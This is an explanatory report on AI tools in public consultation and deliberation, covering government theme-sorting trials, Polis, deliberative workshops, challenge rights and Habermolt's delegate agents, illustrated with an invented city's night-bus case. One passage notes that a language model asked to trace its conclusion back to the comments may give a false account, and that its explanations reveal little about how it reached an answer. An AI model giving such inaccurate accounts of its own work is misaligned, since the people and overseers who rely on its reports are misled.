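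### Three models and one vote

Suppose three models decide whether the theme "night service" applies to a comment, and each is right 85% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are. If their errors are independent, the probability is

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.614 + 0.325 = 0.939

or about 94%. Over 20,000 such decisions, the vote would reduce the number of errors from 3,000 to about 1,200. But if the models always make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 85% of the time, and the city pays for three models to get the accuracy of one.

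The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose 10% of comments, perhaps sarcastic ones, mislead all three models, and the models' other errors are independent. Each model is still right 85% of the time, but the majority vote is right about 89% of the time.

CAT's models all belong to the Gemini family, so they may well share weaknesses. The Department for Transport nevertheless found that voting improved the assignment of themes, particularly the ranking of themes by frequency. It also tried to identify doubtful labels from the probabilities that the models gave their own answers, but these were close to 100% for every label tested, including ones that reviewers considered wrong. The department now suggests using disagreement between models to decide which responses people should check. That would miss comments that all the models label wrongly in the same way.

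People can catch some of these shared errors. The Scottish Government's *Fairer Council Tax* also used three models in a voting scheme, for a consultation on council tax, a local property tax. Two members of its research team reviewed the assigned themes at least three times for each version of the models, corrected mistakes and used them to improve the next version. This takes longer than CAT's optional check but doesn't rely on the models to identify their own hard cases.

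### The hours behind Consult

Consult is a similar tool from the Incubator for AI, a team inside the UK government. It groups responses into possible themes. Policy staff revise and approve the list, and language models then assign the approved themes to the responses. In the published trials, reviewers saw each response alongside Consult's choices and ticked or unticked themes.

| Trial, 2025 | Human checking | F1, Consult and people | F1, people with each other |
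|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | Median of 23 seconds per response | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Water regulation, England and Wales | 22 hours in total | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits and employment support, UK | 125 reviewers, median of 19 seconds | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The benefits trial is the largest, with 87,738 responses checked. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) concludes that Consult agreed with reviewers more than reviewers agreed with each other. However, the two scores come from different phases. Pairs of reviewers first scored 0.71 for agreement with each other. Policy experts then gave more feedback on the themes, and Consult scored 0.82 for agreement with single reviewers afterwards.

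Scores in the same trial changed considerably between phases. For responses from an online campaign, which the team analysed separately, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against the reviewers in the first phase, slightly below the 0.48 the reviewers scored with each other. In the second phase it scored 0.86. The reviewers also started with Consult's ticks already entered, and leaving a tick alone takes less effort than changing it. Still, the trial shows that most people who checked the labels could accept them, since they changed nothing in 73% of responses.

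The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to the review of water regulation in about two hours for £240. Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult, which had two chances to find a match. The F1 scores give a fairer comparison and show a smaller advantage.

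The experts' 22 hours of checking averages 1.6 seconds for each of the 50,000 responses. At the Scottish trial's median of 23 seconds, they could have checked about 3,400. The government adds that the team reviewed responses from stakeholders manually and in detail. If "stakeholders" mainly means organisations, a water company's submission got a careful human reading that most residents' comments did not. Sorting by AI does not make treatment equal if only some people's comments also get that careful reading.

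*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff in the Scottish trial could check labels quickly but found approving the themes slow and demanding, and it did not get easier with practice. Staff first saw three example responses per theme, which were too few to judge the theme by, so the developers raised the number to ten. Some staff felt that the list had to be perfect because they could not edit it after approval.

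The label "Other" means that the respondent gave a reason that was not on the list. Reviewers added it to 14% of responses. Consult used the label 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added it, they also removed Consult's label "No reason given". In the invented city, Consult would be making the same error if it recorded a baker who asks for a night bus as someone who gave no reason for her view.

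When reviewers returned to these responses, they often found that the missing theme had been in Consult's original long list but was lost when the software shortened the list and staff revised it. The reviewers concluded that they should have trusted the original themes more and changed them less. Makinson and colleagues recommend starting the review with more of the long list. For the city, that means keeping rejected themes where staff and residents can find them, since human reviewers can also remove themes like the night bus.

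Checking every response may be feasible. At 19 to 23 seconds each, 20,000 comments would take between 106 and 128 hours. The real total would be higher, because over a fifth of responses in the trials took more than a minute, but one official could probably finish in a month or two. The UK government plans to go further and use Consult on major consultations without having officials read every response, though officials would still review the themes and the sorting through a dashboard.

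The city would save time that way, but it might miss its most useful comments, the ones that raise a theme not on the list. In the benefits trial, reviewers marked 4.5% of responses as containing such a theme. At that rate the city would have 900 of these comments, which one person could read in about a day. But the reviewers found such responses by checking the labels one at a time, and Consult did not have the option to mark them. If nobody does the full check, the city needs another way to find these comments, such as reading a random sample of those the software has set aside.

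### Sorting by the participants' own votes

Polis, an online platform for large groups, relies on participants for much of the sorting. They write short statements and vote on other people's by agreeing, disagreeing or passing. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, call the resulting table a will matrix. Each row is a person, each column is a statement and each cell holds a vote. Many cells stay empty because few people vote on every statement.

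The software compares the rows and draws a map that places people with similar votes close together. It then divides the map into clusters. Nobody has to identify as a driver or a cyclist, because the groups come from how people vote. Polis looks for statements that have support in every cluster, even if other statements have more votes in total. In simplified form, its formula takes the share of people who agree in each cluster and multiplies those shares together.

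Suppose 1,000 residents of the city vote and form two clusters, one of 700 people who mostly drive and one of 300 who mostly take the bus.

| Statement | Drivers who agree | Bus users who agree | All who agree | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make city-centre parking free | 95% | 20% | 72.5% | 0.19 |
| Run a bus for night-shift workers | 65% | 70% | 66.5% | 0.46 |

Free parking gets more votes in total, but the night bus has a clearly higher product. The smaller cluster counts as much as the larger one, and weak support in either lowers the product. This could help the porters, who are too few to form their own cluster but may have sympathisers in both.

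Revel and Pénigaud use the term "bridging hypothesis" for the underlying assumption that a statement represents the group if people who otherwise have little in common endorse it. They stress that this is a design choice, just as a pollster chooses to treat a random sample as representative. The choice has drawbacks. "Buses should be on time" would score very well, but the council would learn nothing from it. A proposal for a bus lane that one cluster badly needs and the other opposes would score poorly, even though an assembly might learn more from discussing it.

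Polis is also subject to the other filters. Revel and Pénigaud quote its founder, Colin Megill, as saying that Polis conversations are labour-intensive to moderate effectively. A statement that moderators reject never gets a column in the table, and one that few people see may not get enough votes to show how much support it has.

Comment recommendation is a gentler kind of ranking that hides no comments. Enríquez and colleagues include it among the tasks that would be too expensive for human moderators when tens of thousands of people take part at once. An extension of adhocracy+, an open-source participation platform, uses AI to recommend comments that take a different position from the reader's own. In the city, a driver who has written against bus lanes might see a cleaner's account of walking home at three in the morning. If the suggestion is poor, the driver loses a minute but can still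 read every other comment.

A recommender still influences what people read, because few people will scroll through 20,000 comments to find those it never suggests. The city could reduce this effect by adding some randomly chosen comments to the recommendations. That would give the 60 night-bus comments some readers even if the software recommended none of them.

### Who sets the assembly's agenda

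An assembly that meets for a few weekends might have time for ten of the 40 themes. If the city picks the ten most common, the assembly won't discuss the night bus, which has 60 comments, even if the software has labelled all of them correctly.

The official trials mostly tested whether common themes keep their rank. In the benefits trial, themes moved by half a place on average when reviewers corrected the labels, but the Incubator for AI left out themes found in fewer than 5% of responses. The same cutoff in the city would exclude any theme with fewer than 1,000 comments. A filter can therefore do very well on this measure and still miss the porters' comments entirely.

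The Department for Transport warns that how often a theme appears does not determine how much it should influence policy, and the same applies to an agenda. A high count may only reflect a well-organised campaign. The city could give seven places to common themes and let assembly members choose the other three from the full list, including the golden insights, with the original comments attached. Members could then decide whether to spend an hour on the 60 people without a bus home.

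*Consult*, the official record of the tool from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), states that Consult has no appeals process because it makes no decisions. Officials do write the report and ministers set the policy, but if the city takes the assembly's agenda directly from the themes the software finds most common, the porters need a chance to object before the first weekend.

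## The case for giving participants control of the system itself

Supporters of participant control argue that letting people correct the software's outputs is not enough if others chose which documents it reads, which categories it uses and what instructions it gets. For example, a porter who notices that the night bus is missing from the list of themes can ask the city to add it, but other people made all those choices before she saw any list.

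Suppose the invented city gives a language model last year's passenger counts and asks how to improve the busiest routes. The counts show nobody travelling at 3 a.m. because no bus runs then, and the question also excludes quiet routes. Residents could correct every factual error in the answer, but it still would not include a night bus unless they changed the data or the question.

Sometimes an early choice also determines who is there to make corrections. *From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning et al., 2026) cites research on the Global Assembly, a worldwide citizens' assembly on climate change. An algorithm used for the assembly excluded participants from Pacific Island states on grounds of fairness, although climate change affects those states more than most.

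### Who sits in the loop

Ohren and colleagues contrast their proposal, democracy-in-the-loop, with two older ideas about controlling AI. In a human-in-the-loop system, an operator supervises the software and handles exceptions. In the city, the operator could be an official who moves a comment from "bus frequency" to "night service". She probably can't abandon the 40 themes or buy different software. Ohren and colleagues object that one person stands in for all of society, often has no power to challenge the system's assumptions, and usually has the job of keeping it efficient or preventing disasters.

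The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan extended this idea in 2018 to society-in-the-loop, in which developers build the public's values into the system, including how people would trade one goal against another. The city might survey residents on whether the software should favour common complaints or urgent ones, then set it to match their answers. But this approach often assumes that society shares one set of values, and it tends to collect people's input without letting them keep discussing it. If drivers outnumber night workers in the survey, the setting will reflect the drivers' priorities more, and the night workers can't reopen the question once they see the effects.

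With democracy-in-the-loop, a deliberative group such as a citizens' assembly takes the operator's place. Its members see which values the system contains, argue about them and keep adjusting the system while they use it. In the city, they could split "bus frequency" into two themes, add the hospital's shift times to the sources and run the analysis again.

Members would also need the right to ask why the system works as it does. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes explanations, which are factual, from justifications, which defend a choice. A developer can explain that the software filed the porter's comment under "bus frequency" because its wording resembled other comments there. To justify that decision, the city would have to defend having no theme for night services.

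Ohren and colleagues accept that participants cannot redesign everything, and they see making the design choices visible as a first step. This aim is more modest than the name "democracy-in-the-loop" suggests.

### Slowing people down on purpose

The main tool of democracy-in-the-loop is meaningful friction, a deliberate slowdown that prompts people to reflect. Software designers usually try to remove such slowdowns. An assembly member who can produce a briefing with one click may never think about the question she asked, but if her table has to agree on the question first, she will probably hear that somebody else wanted to ask a different one.

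Some friction slows people down without giving them anything to think about, such as a login page that fails repeatedly. Friction can also be manipulative. For example, the city could require a written reason from anyone who wants to add a theme and ask nothing of those who accept the existing list. Ohren and colleagues warn that friction is never neutral, because whoever designs it holds power over the discussion. They recommend showing participants where the friction is and, where possible, letting them change it.

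### Four workshops in 2024

The team tried these ideas in the Digital Democracy Lab, a series of workshops in an EU-funded project called Knowledge Technologies for Democracy (KT4D).

| City | Date in 2024 | Length | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels | 15 October | 2.5 hours | About 30, half from policymaking bodies and 40% from civil society organisations |
| Kraków | 25 October | 5 hours | 16 economics students |
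| Madrid | 29 October | 5 hours | 12 people aged 18 to 70 with backgrounds in community education and lifelong learning |
| Dublin | 13 November | 2.5 hours | 12 people from the technology and design sectors |

All four groups discussed how the EU could support a fair transition for workers as AI changes the labour market. They talked face to face and consulted a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. The chatbot used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a set of documents and passes them to the model along with the question. The set contained ten academic papers, ten policy documents and ten news articles. Participants could see all 30 and choose which ones to use.

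Early in the workshop, each person answered a 30-question quiz about technology, society and the economy. The software then assigned them one of eight personas, such as "market proponent", "technology skeptic" or "worker advocate", which influenced how the chatbot framed its answers. Many online services profile their users without showing them the result, so the organisers made the profiling visible to start a discussion. Many participants found the personas polarising and too simple. Some worried the personas would create echo chambers, and others wanted future tools to look for shared values instead.

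Participants also disagreed about which sources to trust. Those in Kraków dismissed material from government agencies, while some in Madrid were uneasy about news media. No fixed set of documents would have satisfied both groups, which is a good argument for letting participants choose. But a group that dropped all ten policy documents because it distrusted governments would lose a third of its evidence, and a majority could remove the sources a minority relies on.

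Participants could question the chatbot only as a group. They had to agree on a single prompt, which a facilitator typed in, and everyone saw the answer on a shared screen. In several sessions, this led people to discuss what they wanted to find out before making recommendations. They argued about wording and the assumptions behind it. The invented city's assembly might argue similarly over whether to ask "How can we improve the buses?" or "Who can't get home by bus?"

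The system's answer was a one-page policy paper in a flat, bureaucratic style, which the designers chose to invite criticism. Participants asked what the paper had left out, disputed the weight it gave to different sources, and pointed out contradictions and oversimplifications. They also thought the AI-generated videos explaining the system were simplistic. In Madrid and Kraków, participants wanted answers about their own cities' problems, which the chatbot could not give. KT4D's *Digital Democracy Lab Demonstrator Platform*, a factsheet on the software, lists a function for uploading documents, so another group could try to fill such gaps itself.

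The four workshops involved only about 70 people, most of them students or professionals. A partner NGO recruited the Madrid group, which was closest to the general public. In an early announcement for the Dublin workshop, *KT4D's Digital Democracy Lab*, the ADAPT Centre called for software engineers and developers and promised them access to the system's back end. People who give up an evening for such access are probably more inclined than most to question software.

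The findings come from field notes and hour-long debriefs with the facilitators, who belonged to the project's partner organisations. The study had no comparison group using an ordinary chatbot, so the criticism may have come from the friction, from skilled facilitators or from the kind of people who attended. Ohren and colleagues report that participants responded to friction with curiosity instead of frustration, but they also describe some technical faults as more frustrating than useful.

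The workshops did not feed into a real decision either, so nobody had much reason to fight over the prompt. Tessler and colleagues, who favour AI mediation, ask whether people would still take part in good faith if the political stakes were real. In the city, drivers who oppose a bus lane might work hard to control the question.

GPT-4 is now several generations old. A current model would probably contain more information about Madrid, but it might also write a more polished paper with fewer obvious faults. KT4D's research found that people often trust AI output too much, especially when it sounds expert, so the bureaucratic style seems unlikely to have been enough to make participants sceptical.

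The workshops tested friction more than control. Participants chose the question and the sources, but the eight personas they objected to were fixed.

### The right to challenge a clause

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes narrower but more precisely defined rights, which would let participants trace, contest and reshape how a group statement represents them. In this design, which Zaghouani calls symbiotic scaffolding, the AI organises contributions and drafts text, while people interpret, challenge and approve it.

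The software first groups similar contributions without looking for a consensus. It then drafts several statements, each of which must cover the main groups, include at least one minority criticism and name an unresolved conflict. It links every clause to the contributions behind it. To test a link, the software removes the contribution and generates the clause again. If the clause hardly changes, the contribution probably had little influence on it.

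Zaghouani illustrates the process with an imaginary discussion of urban transport among 200 people, 12 of whom want better disability access. The draft mentions "inclusive design", but one of the 12 objects that it leaves out their main point, wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The software offers her three new versions of the clause, she picks one, and the system logs the change. At the end, a random subset of participants reviews the text, and the whole group votes on it after any revisions.

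Each person can normally make three challenges per round. Members of under-represented groups get more, for example 3 + 2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the group's share of representation. If that means its share of participants, *p* is 0.06 for the 12 people, and each gets 4.88 challenges, which rounds to five. Together they have 60, while a group of 100 people with the basic allowance has 300. The bonus helps each member of a small group but does not give the groups equal power.

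Participants can also force the statement to be reconsidered if 20% of those active support this. If all 200 were active, that would take 40 people, so the 12 would need 28 others to join them. A single facilitator can veto any output by documenting a reason, so facilitators would still have far more power than any participant.

The part of the proposal that comes closest to control of the system concerns how the software chooses between draft statements. It gives each one a score:

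score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Endorsement is predicted support for the statement. Coverage measures how well the statement reflects all the groups, and diversity measures how well it reflects minority groups. Erasure measures how much important criticism it leaves out. The Greek letters are the weights on each measure.

Suppose two statements on the city's buses differ only in their scores for endorsement and diversity. Statement A scores 0.9 for endorsement and 0.3 for diversity, while statement B, which includes the night bus, scores 0.7 and 0.8. With weights of 0.8 for endorsement and 0.2 for diversity, A wins 0.78 to 0.72, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, B wins 0.74 to 0.66. Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide which statement wins before anyone has written a comment.

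Zaghouani wants facilitators and participants' representatives to agree on a range for each weight in advance and sign it as a "deliberation constitution". The range would have to be narrow, because a facilitator could still choose the winner if it allowed both settings above.

Nobody has tested the framework yet. Zaghouani outlines an experiment with about 750 people in five groups, which would compare the full system against human facilitation, AI mediation alone, a version without the links, and a version without the challenges. The experiment would cost an estimated $11,000 to $15,000 and provide the comparison that the KT4D workshops lacked.

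The staffing estimates look optimistic. They allow four hours of facilitator review for 5,000 participants. If 5% of participants each made one challenge, facilitators would have less than a minute to review each one. The software could settle some challenges without a facilitator, as in the disability example, but it would then be judging complaints about its own text.

### Whether people leave more capable

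People who don't know what to ask gain little from the right to change a prompt. DemocracyNext, an international research and action institute, therefore judges AI tools by how they affect people's abilities. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue that a deliberation should not only produce a recommendation but also leave its participants better at deliberating. They name seven "muscles" that weaken without exercise: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation.

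They borrow the scientist David Krakauer's test of whether people keep an ability after the tool is gone. An abacus is complementary because people who have trained with one can still do arithmetic without it. A tool is competitive if the ability declines without it.

On this view, participants lose almost nothing when AI handles transcription, translation and scheduling. When AI drafts a summary, it does some of their work for them, which may be acceptable if they then question and revise the draft. But if AI takes over making sense of the discussion, facilitating it or dealing with other people's emotions, it removes the activity that makes the event a deliberation. The city's assembly could let software transcribe its table discussions but should group the ideas itself, or at least rework the software's grouping.

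Chwalisz and colleagues doubt that the Habermas Machine's process counts as deliberation, because participants never interact directly. This seems too strong, since participants write reasons, criticise a draft and compare alternatives. But they don't practise listening to an angry stranger, as an assembly member may have to.

Some facilitators have seen a milder version of the problem, and told DemocracyNext's network that participants lose energy when AI takes over finding themes. A 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, used AI more cautiously. Members deliberated in seven languages, and Dembrane's software gave each member a summary in their own language after a facilitator had reviewed it. The paper presents this as a complementary use, though one of its four authors is Dembrane's chief executive.

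The evidence for the general argument is still thin. Chwalisz and colleagues mostly reason about what a tool is likely to do and leave developing measures for the seven abilities to future research. They cite an experiment in which ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading tasks reduced people's performance once the help stopped, but group deliberation may work differently.

They also connect participants' control to ownership. An assembly might spend two weekends learning to direct a model, and the supplier could then withdraw it or raise its price. They favour open or publicly developed models, even if these are worse at first. Tessler and colleagues leave open who should train and deploy an AI mediator. Unless the city settles this in its contract, members may control only the prompt, with the rest of the system left to the supplier.

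### Who can afford the extra time

All of this takes time, and some people have much more than others. Enríquez and colleagues treat many kinds of friction as barriers to deliberation. They argue that too much complex information may particularly disadvantage people with less time or education, and that public hearings tend to exclude shift workers and working parents. A baker who starts work at four in the morning is unlikely to spend an evening debating the wording of a prompt. Zaghouani also admits that people with more time, digital skills or experience of institutions may dominate the challenges.

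Friction also places demands on organisers. Ohren and colleagues found that it sometimes made discussions slower or more complex, and that it needs facilitators who can question the technology as rigorously as the policy. Edmond and colleagues, in *Inclusivity in AI-Enhanced Democracy*, link friction to critical digital literacy among users and policymakers, which a city can't assume its residents have. A session as long as Madrid's would take up a sixth of a 30-hour assembly.

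Defenders reply that much of this time is not lost, because arguing about the question is part of deliberating. Enríquez and colleagues, who want AI to speed up access to information but not people's thinking, partly agree. They recommend some friction to stop people from accepting AI-generated conclusions without question. So the two sides disagree mostly about where to put the friction. Translation and transcription could also save some of the hours an assembly spends on its prompt.

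The defenders' answer on inequality is less convincing. Zaghouani's extra challenges do not give people like the baker more time to take part, though he also calls for accessible tools, active recruitment and monitoring of who participates. Ohren and colleagues leave it to future work to determine how to make friction accessible to diverse participants.

The burden is easier to share in an assembly than in a consultation. The city can pay the assembly's 50 members, provide childcare and schedule the slow work on sources, categories and prompts for when they are all present. The consultation's 20,000 commenters use their own time, so objecting to a theme should take them a minute at most. But a random draw of 50 may well contain no night workers, so the city would then need to invite some of the porters and bakers before the assembly agrees on its question.

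## The cases for keeping AI advisory and for delegating more to it

Even if residents control the sources, the categories and the prompt, they still have to decide how much authority the result gets. Suppose the invented city's software produces a statement that residents want a night bus and would accept higher parking charges to pay for it. The council could treat the statement as one more piece of information, or it could promise in advance to implement it. Some theorists think a council should never make that promise. Others would delegate much more to AI and let agents take part for residents who are too busy.

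### Compasses and fixed points

Revel and Pénigaud want people to use AI-generated syntheses of public opinion as compasses, which help travellers find their bearings but let them choose their route. They contrast a compass with a geodetic marker, a fixed point that surveyors measure from. They fear that officials will treat a synthesis as a fixed point, as if the software had measured what the people want.

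They start from the premise that there is no collective will to measure independently of the procedure for finding it. Their example, which has seven voters, can be adapted to bus services. Four residents rank daytime services first, a night bus second and lower fares third. Two prefer the night bus, then fares, then daytime services, and one prefers fares, then the night bus, then daytime services. If the city counts only first choices, daytime services win with four votes. If it uses the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, the night bus wins with 9 points, against 8 for daytime services and 4 for fares. Both rules are reasonable, but they produce different winners from the same preferences.

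Preferences also depend on how the city asks. A secret ballot protects people from pressure, while a public one makes them accountable for their choice. The two can produce different results, and neither is a better measure of what residents really want.

This premise does not by itself favour voting over AI, since election results also depend on the rules used. Revel and Pénigaud recognise the problem and ask why a sophisticated AI process shouldn't replace something as imperfect as voting. The premise does rule out any claim that software has found the people's true will. Revel and Pénigaud consider that claim dangerous because anyone who disagreed with the result would seem to be opposing the people. They need other premises to show why a vote can be binding when an AI synthesis cannot.

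One argument for keeping AI advisory is that people can follow a vote. Each voter knows that every ballot counts once and that everyone else knows this too. Revel and Pénigaud argue that political consent requires this, because people cannot consent to rules they do not understand. A language model turns 20,000 comments into a paragraph through calculations that nobody can follow, so a porter can't verify that her comment counted as much as a lawyer's. If she asks the model to trace its conclusion back to the comments, the answer may be false.

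Few voters could work out a result under a complicated voting rule such as the Schulze method. But anyone with the ballots can repeat the count and get the same winner, whereas a model may write a different paragraph each time. Being able to check the result seems to matter more than whether every voter understands the arithmetic.

Revel and Pénigaud also argue that a model cannot answer for its output. Councillors who reject the night bus have to give reasons, and voters can remember those reasons at the next election. Churches, unions and states can be answerable in a similar way if they keep to a reasonably coherent position. A language model can produce plausible reasons for almost any choice or its opposite. People make up reasons too, but others can hold them liable. A defender of binding syntheses could reply that the council would answer for whatever it adopted. That reply works if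 councillors were free to refuse the synthesis, but if they had promised to obey it, they could say they hadn't made the decision.

The final premise concerns equal control. In a democracy, people grant authority conditionally and can take it back. If they came to see an AI system as wiser than any human, nobody would feel qualified to overrule it, and they would stop governing themselves as equals. This worry also applies when the AI only advises, because a council that never dares to depart from the AI's synthesis defers to it as completely as if it were binding.

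Revel and Pénigaud place AI within Habermas's two-track model of democracy, in which people discover problems and arguments through informal public debate, while formal institutions make and justify binding decisions. They would use AI on the informal track, and see more promise in grassroots projects than in state consultations. They point out that citizens' assemblies tend to take their questions from their organisers. A residents' group that ran its own open-ended survey could show that the council's question about the busiest routes leaves out problems at night.

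### When a summary becomes a decision

Lazar and Manuali (2024) draw a similar boundary in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*. They review projects from the year or so after GPT-4's release that use language models to summarise contributions, aggregate opinions, represent individuals by predicting their preferences, or facilitate discussion. They judge the benefits for democratic values to be mixed.

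Lazar and Manuali recognise the practical case for summarising large consultations. But summarising groups similar views, and they observe that, taken to the extreme, it becomes a decision procedure that turns many inputs into one output. The city's assembly keeps most of its choices if it receives a briefing on 40 themes, but several have already been made if the briefing reports only that "residents want more frequent buses".

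Conventional voting rules can only aggregate opinions by comparing options on a fixed list, but a language model can also write new options. Lazar and Manuali's main example is Generative Social Choice, a method by Fish and colleagues in which GPT-4 proposes statements and predicts how much each participant would like them. The method aims to select a set of statements that does not ignore any group large and united enough to deserve one. In a test on abortion policy, 84% of participants said that the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

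A city could learn a lot from such a set of statements, but it would still have to choose between people whose interests conflict. Lazar and Manuali argue that where power is unequal and moral disagreement is deep, AI should not replace the fair and transparent procedures people need to reconcile their claims. They also argue that AI should not automate parts of democracy that have value apart from their results. Voting could be one of these, since it treats a cleaner and a company director as equals whoever wins.

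They would therefore keep language models away from formal decisions and use them to strengthen the informal public sphere, where people look for information, organise and hold their leaders to account. The 60 people who want a night bus could use a model to understand the transport budget, find others with the same problem and write to their councillors. This would increase their influence without giving any AI output authority over other residents.

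### Agreement as a target

In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, a 2025 article on the Habermas Machine, Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but has doubts about a machine that generates consensus. The doubts concern the nature of the agreement it reaches, how morally inclusive it is and what kind of rationality it assumes.

According to Zaghouani, Volpe thinks the system misreads Habermas, who treats consensus as a precondition for the discourse that should guide deliberation, not as the goal around which to organise it. On one reading, this means that two residents arguing about a bus lane must each assume that good reasons could persuade the other, or they would just be bargaining, but they don't have to end up agreeing. Software that searches for the statement with the most predicted support makes agreement the goal.

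Some scholars read Habermas as making agreement the aim of communication itself, and others disagree. The practical objection to making an agreed statement binding does not depend on which reading is right. Drivers and bus users might all endorse "a balanced transport network" and still disagree about every bus lane in the city. If that statement were binding, whoever interpreted it would make the real decision.

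Revel and Pénigaud also object to the machine's name, because for Habermas, communication has power when people change their attitudes as they try to justify themselves to each other, and combining separate statements can't replace that. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, similarly objects that the system reduces humans to a secondary role. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (2025), Oleart and Palomo Hernández criticize the wider habit of offering AI as a solution to political problems, which they think takes the politics out of deliberation.

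### Where the blame goes

Parent (2026), in *Democracy as a scaled collective intelligence process*, objects to generative AI in decision-making because it is opaque. Companies usually keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot check it for bias. A model's explanation of its own answer may be plausible, but it reveals little about how the model produced that answer. Parent argues that this opacity benefits some people in power, who can introduce a hidden bias and then blame the software when the decision goes wrong, which makes the system an "accountability sink".

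A human reviewer may just become the person who gets blamed. Parent argues that checking an AI's answer takes as much effort as doing the research, and that models produce text too quickly for anyone to check it thoroughly. If the night bus disappears, the junior official who approved the 40 themes will get the blame, and the manager who bought the software probably won't. The claim about effort seems too strong for some tasks, since reviewers in the UK government's trials typically checked a comment's labels in about 20 seconds. It is more convincing for checking whether rare themes were missed, because a sample of comments can easily miss them too.

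Parent's alternative is a public map of the debate that records questions, proposals and arguments, and that all decisions would be based on. AI could translate technical entries into everyday language, help people clarify what they mean and flag possible contradictions for them to discuss. The proposal is modelled on dialogue mapping, in which a trained person draws the map while a medium-sized group talks. Dialogue mapping has worked less well when participants drew the map themselves at different times, partly because some filled it with side issues. Parent presents the proposal as a research programme. The rules for choosing what to show from a very large map could bring back hidden bias, as Parent admits, and a comment about night buses, for example, could be on the map without anyone seeing it.

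Parent sees nothing inherently wrong with using generative AI in public deliberation if participants understand its strengths and limits. Parent does see a problem when AI makes the decision or when decision-makers consult it privately. By this standard, a confidential AI briefing that councillors are free to ignore could be worse than an AI draft that residents have debated in public, even if the council has promised to follow the residents' final text.

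### What a vote can repair

Suppose the city's 50 assembly members receive an AI draft, criticise it, rewrite two clauses and approve the result by 38 votes to 12. The council has promised to fund whatever they approve. Revel and Pénigaud reject binding uses of AI-generated judgements, but most of their premises do not apply here. Nobody has to pretend that the vote reveals a hidden collective will, and anyone can follow the count. The members can explain their votes, and they were free to say no. Revel and Pénigaud also hold that a synthesis gets its legitimacy from people's free judgement of it and from whether they can reclaim it as their own, and here the members' vote binds the council.

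A vote by 50 people does not automatically have authority over the city's other residents, but that would also be true if they had written every word themselves, without AI.

A simple yes-or-no vote gives much weaker protection. Suppose a city has no night routes and the members disagree about how many to run, with those in the middle of the range wanting three. If everyone prefers the option closer to their own ideal number, those in the middle will vote for one route over none, because one is two away from their ideal and none is three away. They will also vote for five, which is also two away, and their side will have a majority each time. Any draft with one to five routes will pass, so whoever controls the prompt can choose the number. If members can amend the draft, a majority can move it to three.

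One project that Lazar and Manuali describe has more of these protections. Konya and colleagues used AI to draft policies from an online discussion in 2023. Facilitators selected some of the drafts and experts refined them. Participants then gave reasons for and against the policies, which led to more changes. Finally, the public could deliberate and vote on each policy and on the whole set. The facilitators still had a good deal of power over what reached the vote.

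Read strictly, Lazar and Manuali's rule would keep AI out of the city's assembly if the assembly's decisions were binding, however carefully members revised the AI's drafts. A practical advantage of the strict rule is that an outsider can find out fairly easily whether the city used AI to write a draft, while it is much harder to tell whether tired members really reconsidered that draft or just let it through.

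### An agent or an empty chair

All these safeguards help people who take part. The argument for delegation starts with people who don't, such as a baker who can't attend because she goes to bed at eight. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) points out that AI mediation has made the mediator's work faster but has not reduced the effort required of participants, who must still read, write and come back. Without an AI agent, the baker may not take part at all. An agent that knew her working hours could ask for a night bus on her behalf in a dozen consultations she had never heard of.

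People already rely on councillors, unions and lawyers to speak for them, but a councillor has to represent thousands of people at once. An AI agent could represent a single person, who could correct it at any time. In 2019, before today's language models, Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", in which each citizen would have a digital twin that took part on their behalf.

Low and colleagues cite a definition of faithful representation by Jarrett and colleagues, under which the group must reach the same outcome with the agent as it would have reached with the person. This standard is demanding when opinion is closely divided, but less so when one side has a large majority, because a single agent could then misstate its user's views without changing the result.

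### Inside Habermolt

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. When Low and colleagues reported on it in May 2026, it had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

An agent begins by interviewing its user. It saves what it judges worth keeping in a memory, a text document that it uses in every deliberation. If the user sends the agent to a particular deliberation, it interviews her again on that topic. She can also let it act alone. It then runs at intervals she has chosen, looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it rates its memory as sufficient. For each one it writes an opinion, a short text on how she would see the issue, though she may not know that the deliberation exists.

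The agents also write the candidate group statements. Each agent can read all the opinions, propose a statement if an important position seems to be missing, and rank the candidates. The Schulze method then picks a winner from the rankings.

Agents join at different times, so earlier rankings won't include newer statements. The software inserts a new statement in the middle of each existing ranking, where it stays until the agent next runs and can move it. If the baker's agent has ranked four statements and somebody then proposes a night bus, the software puts the proposal third out of five in her ranking, although she would put it first.

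Users can edit the memory, the opinion, the ranking and any statement their agent wrote, or withdraw an opinion. The software recalculates the winner after each change. Once a week, Habermolt also emails each user about one of their agent's recent actions, with a link to correct it. Another language model picks the action it estimates is most likely to misrepresent the user. However, it bases this estimate on the stored memory, so it would struggle to detect an error in the memory itself. If the agent never recorded that the baker works nights, an opinion that ignores night buses will look accurate to the model.

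### Eight users out of 91

Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of Habermolt's own agents, only eight had revised one. Rankings seem to have changed even less, since the data contained exactly one ranking for each agent in each deliberation.

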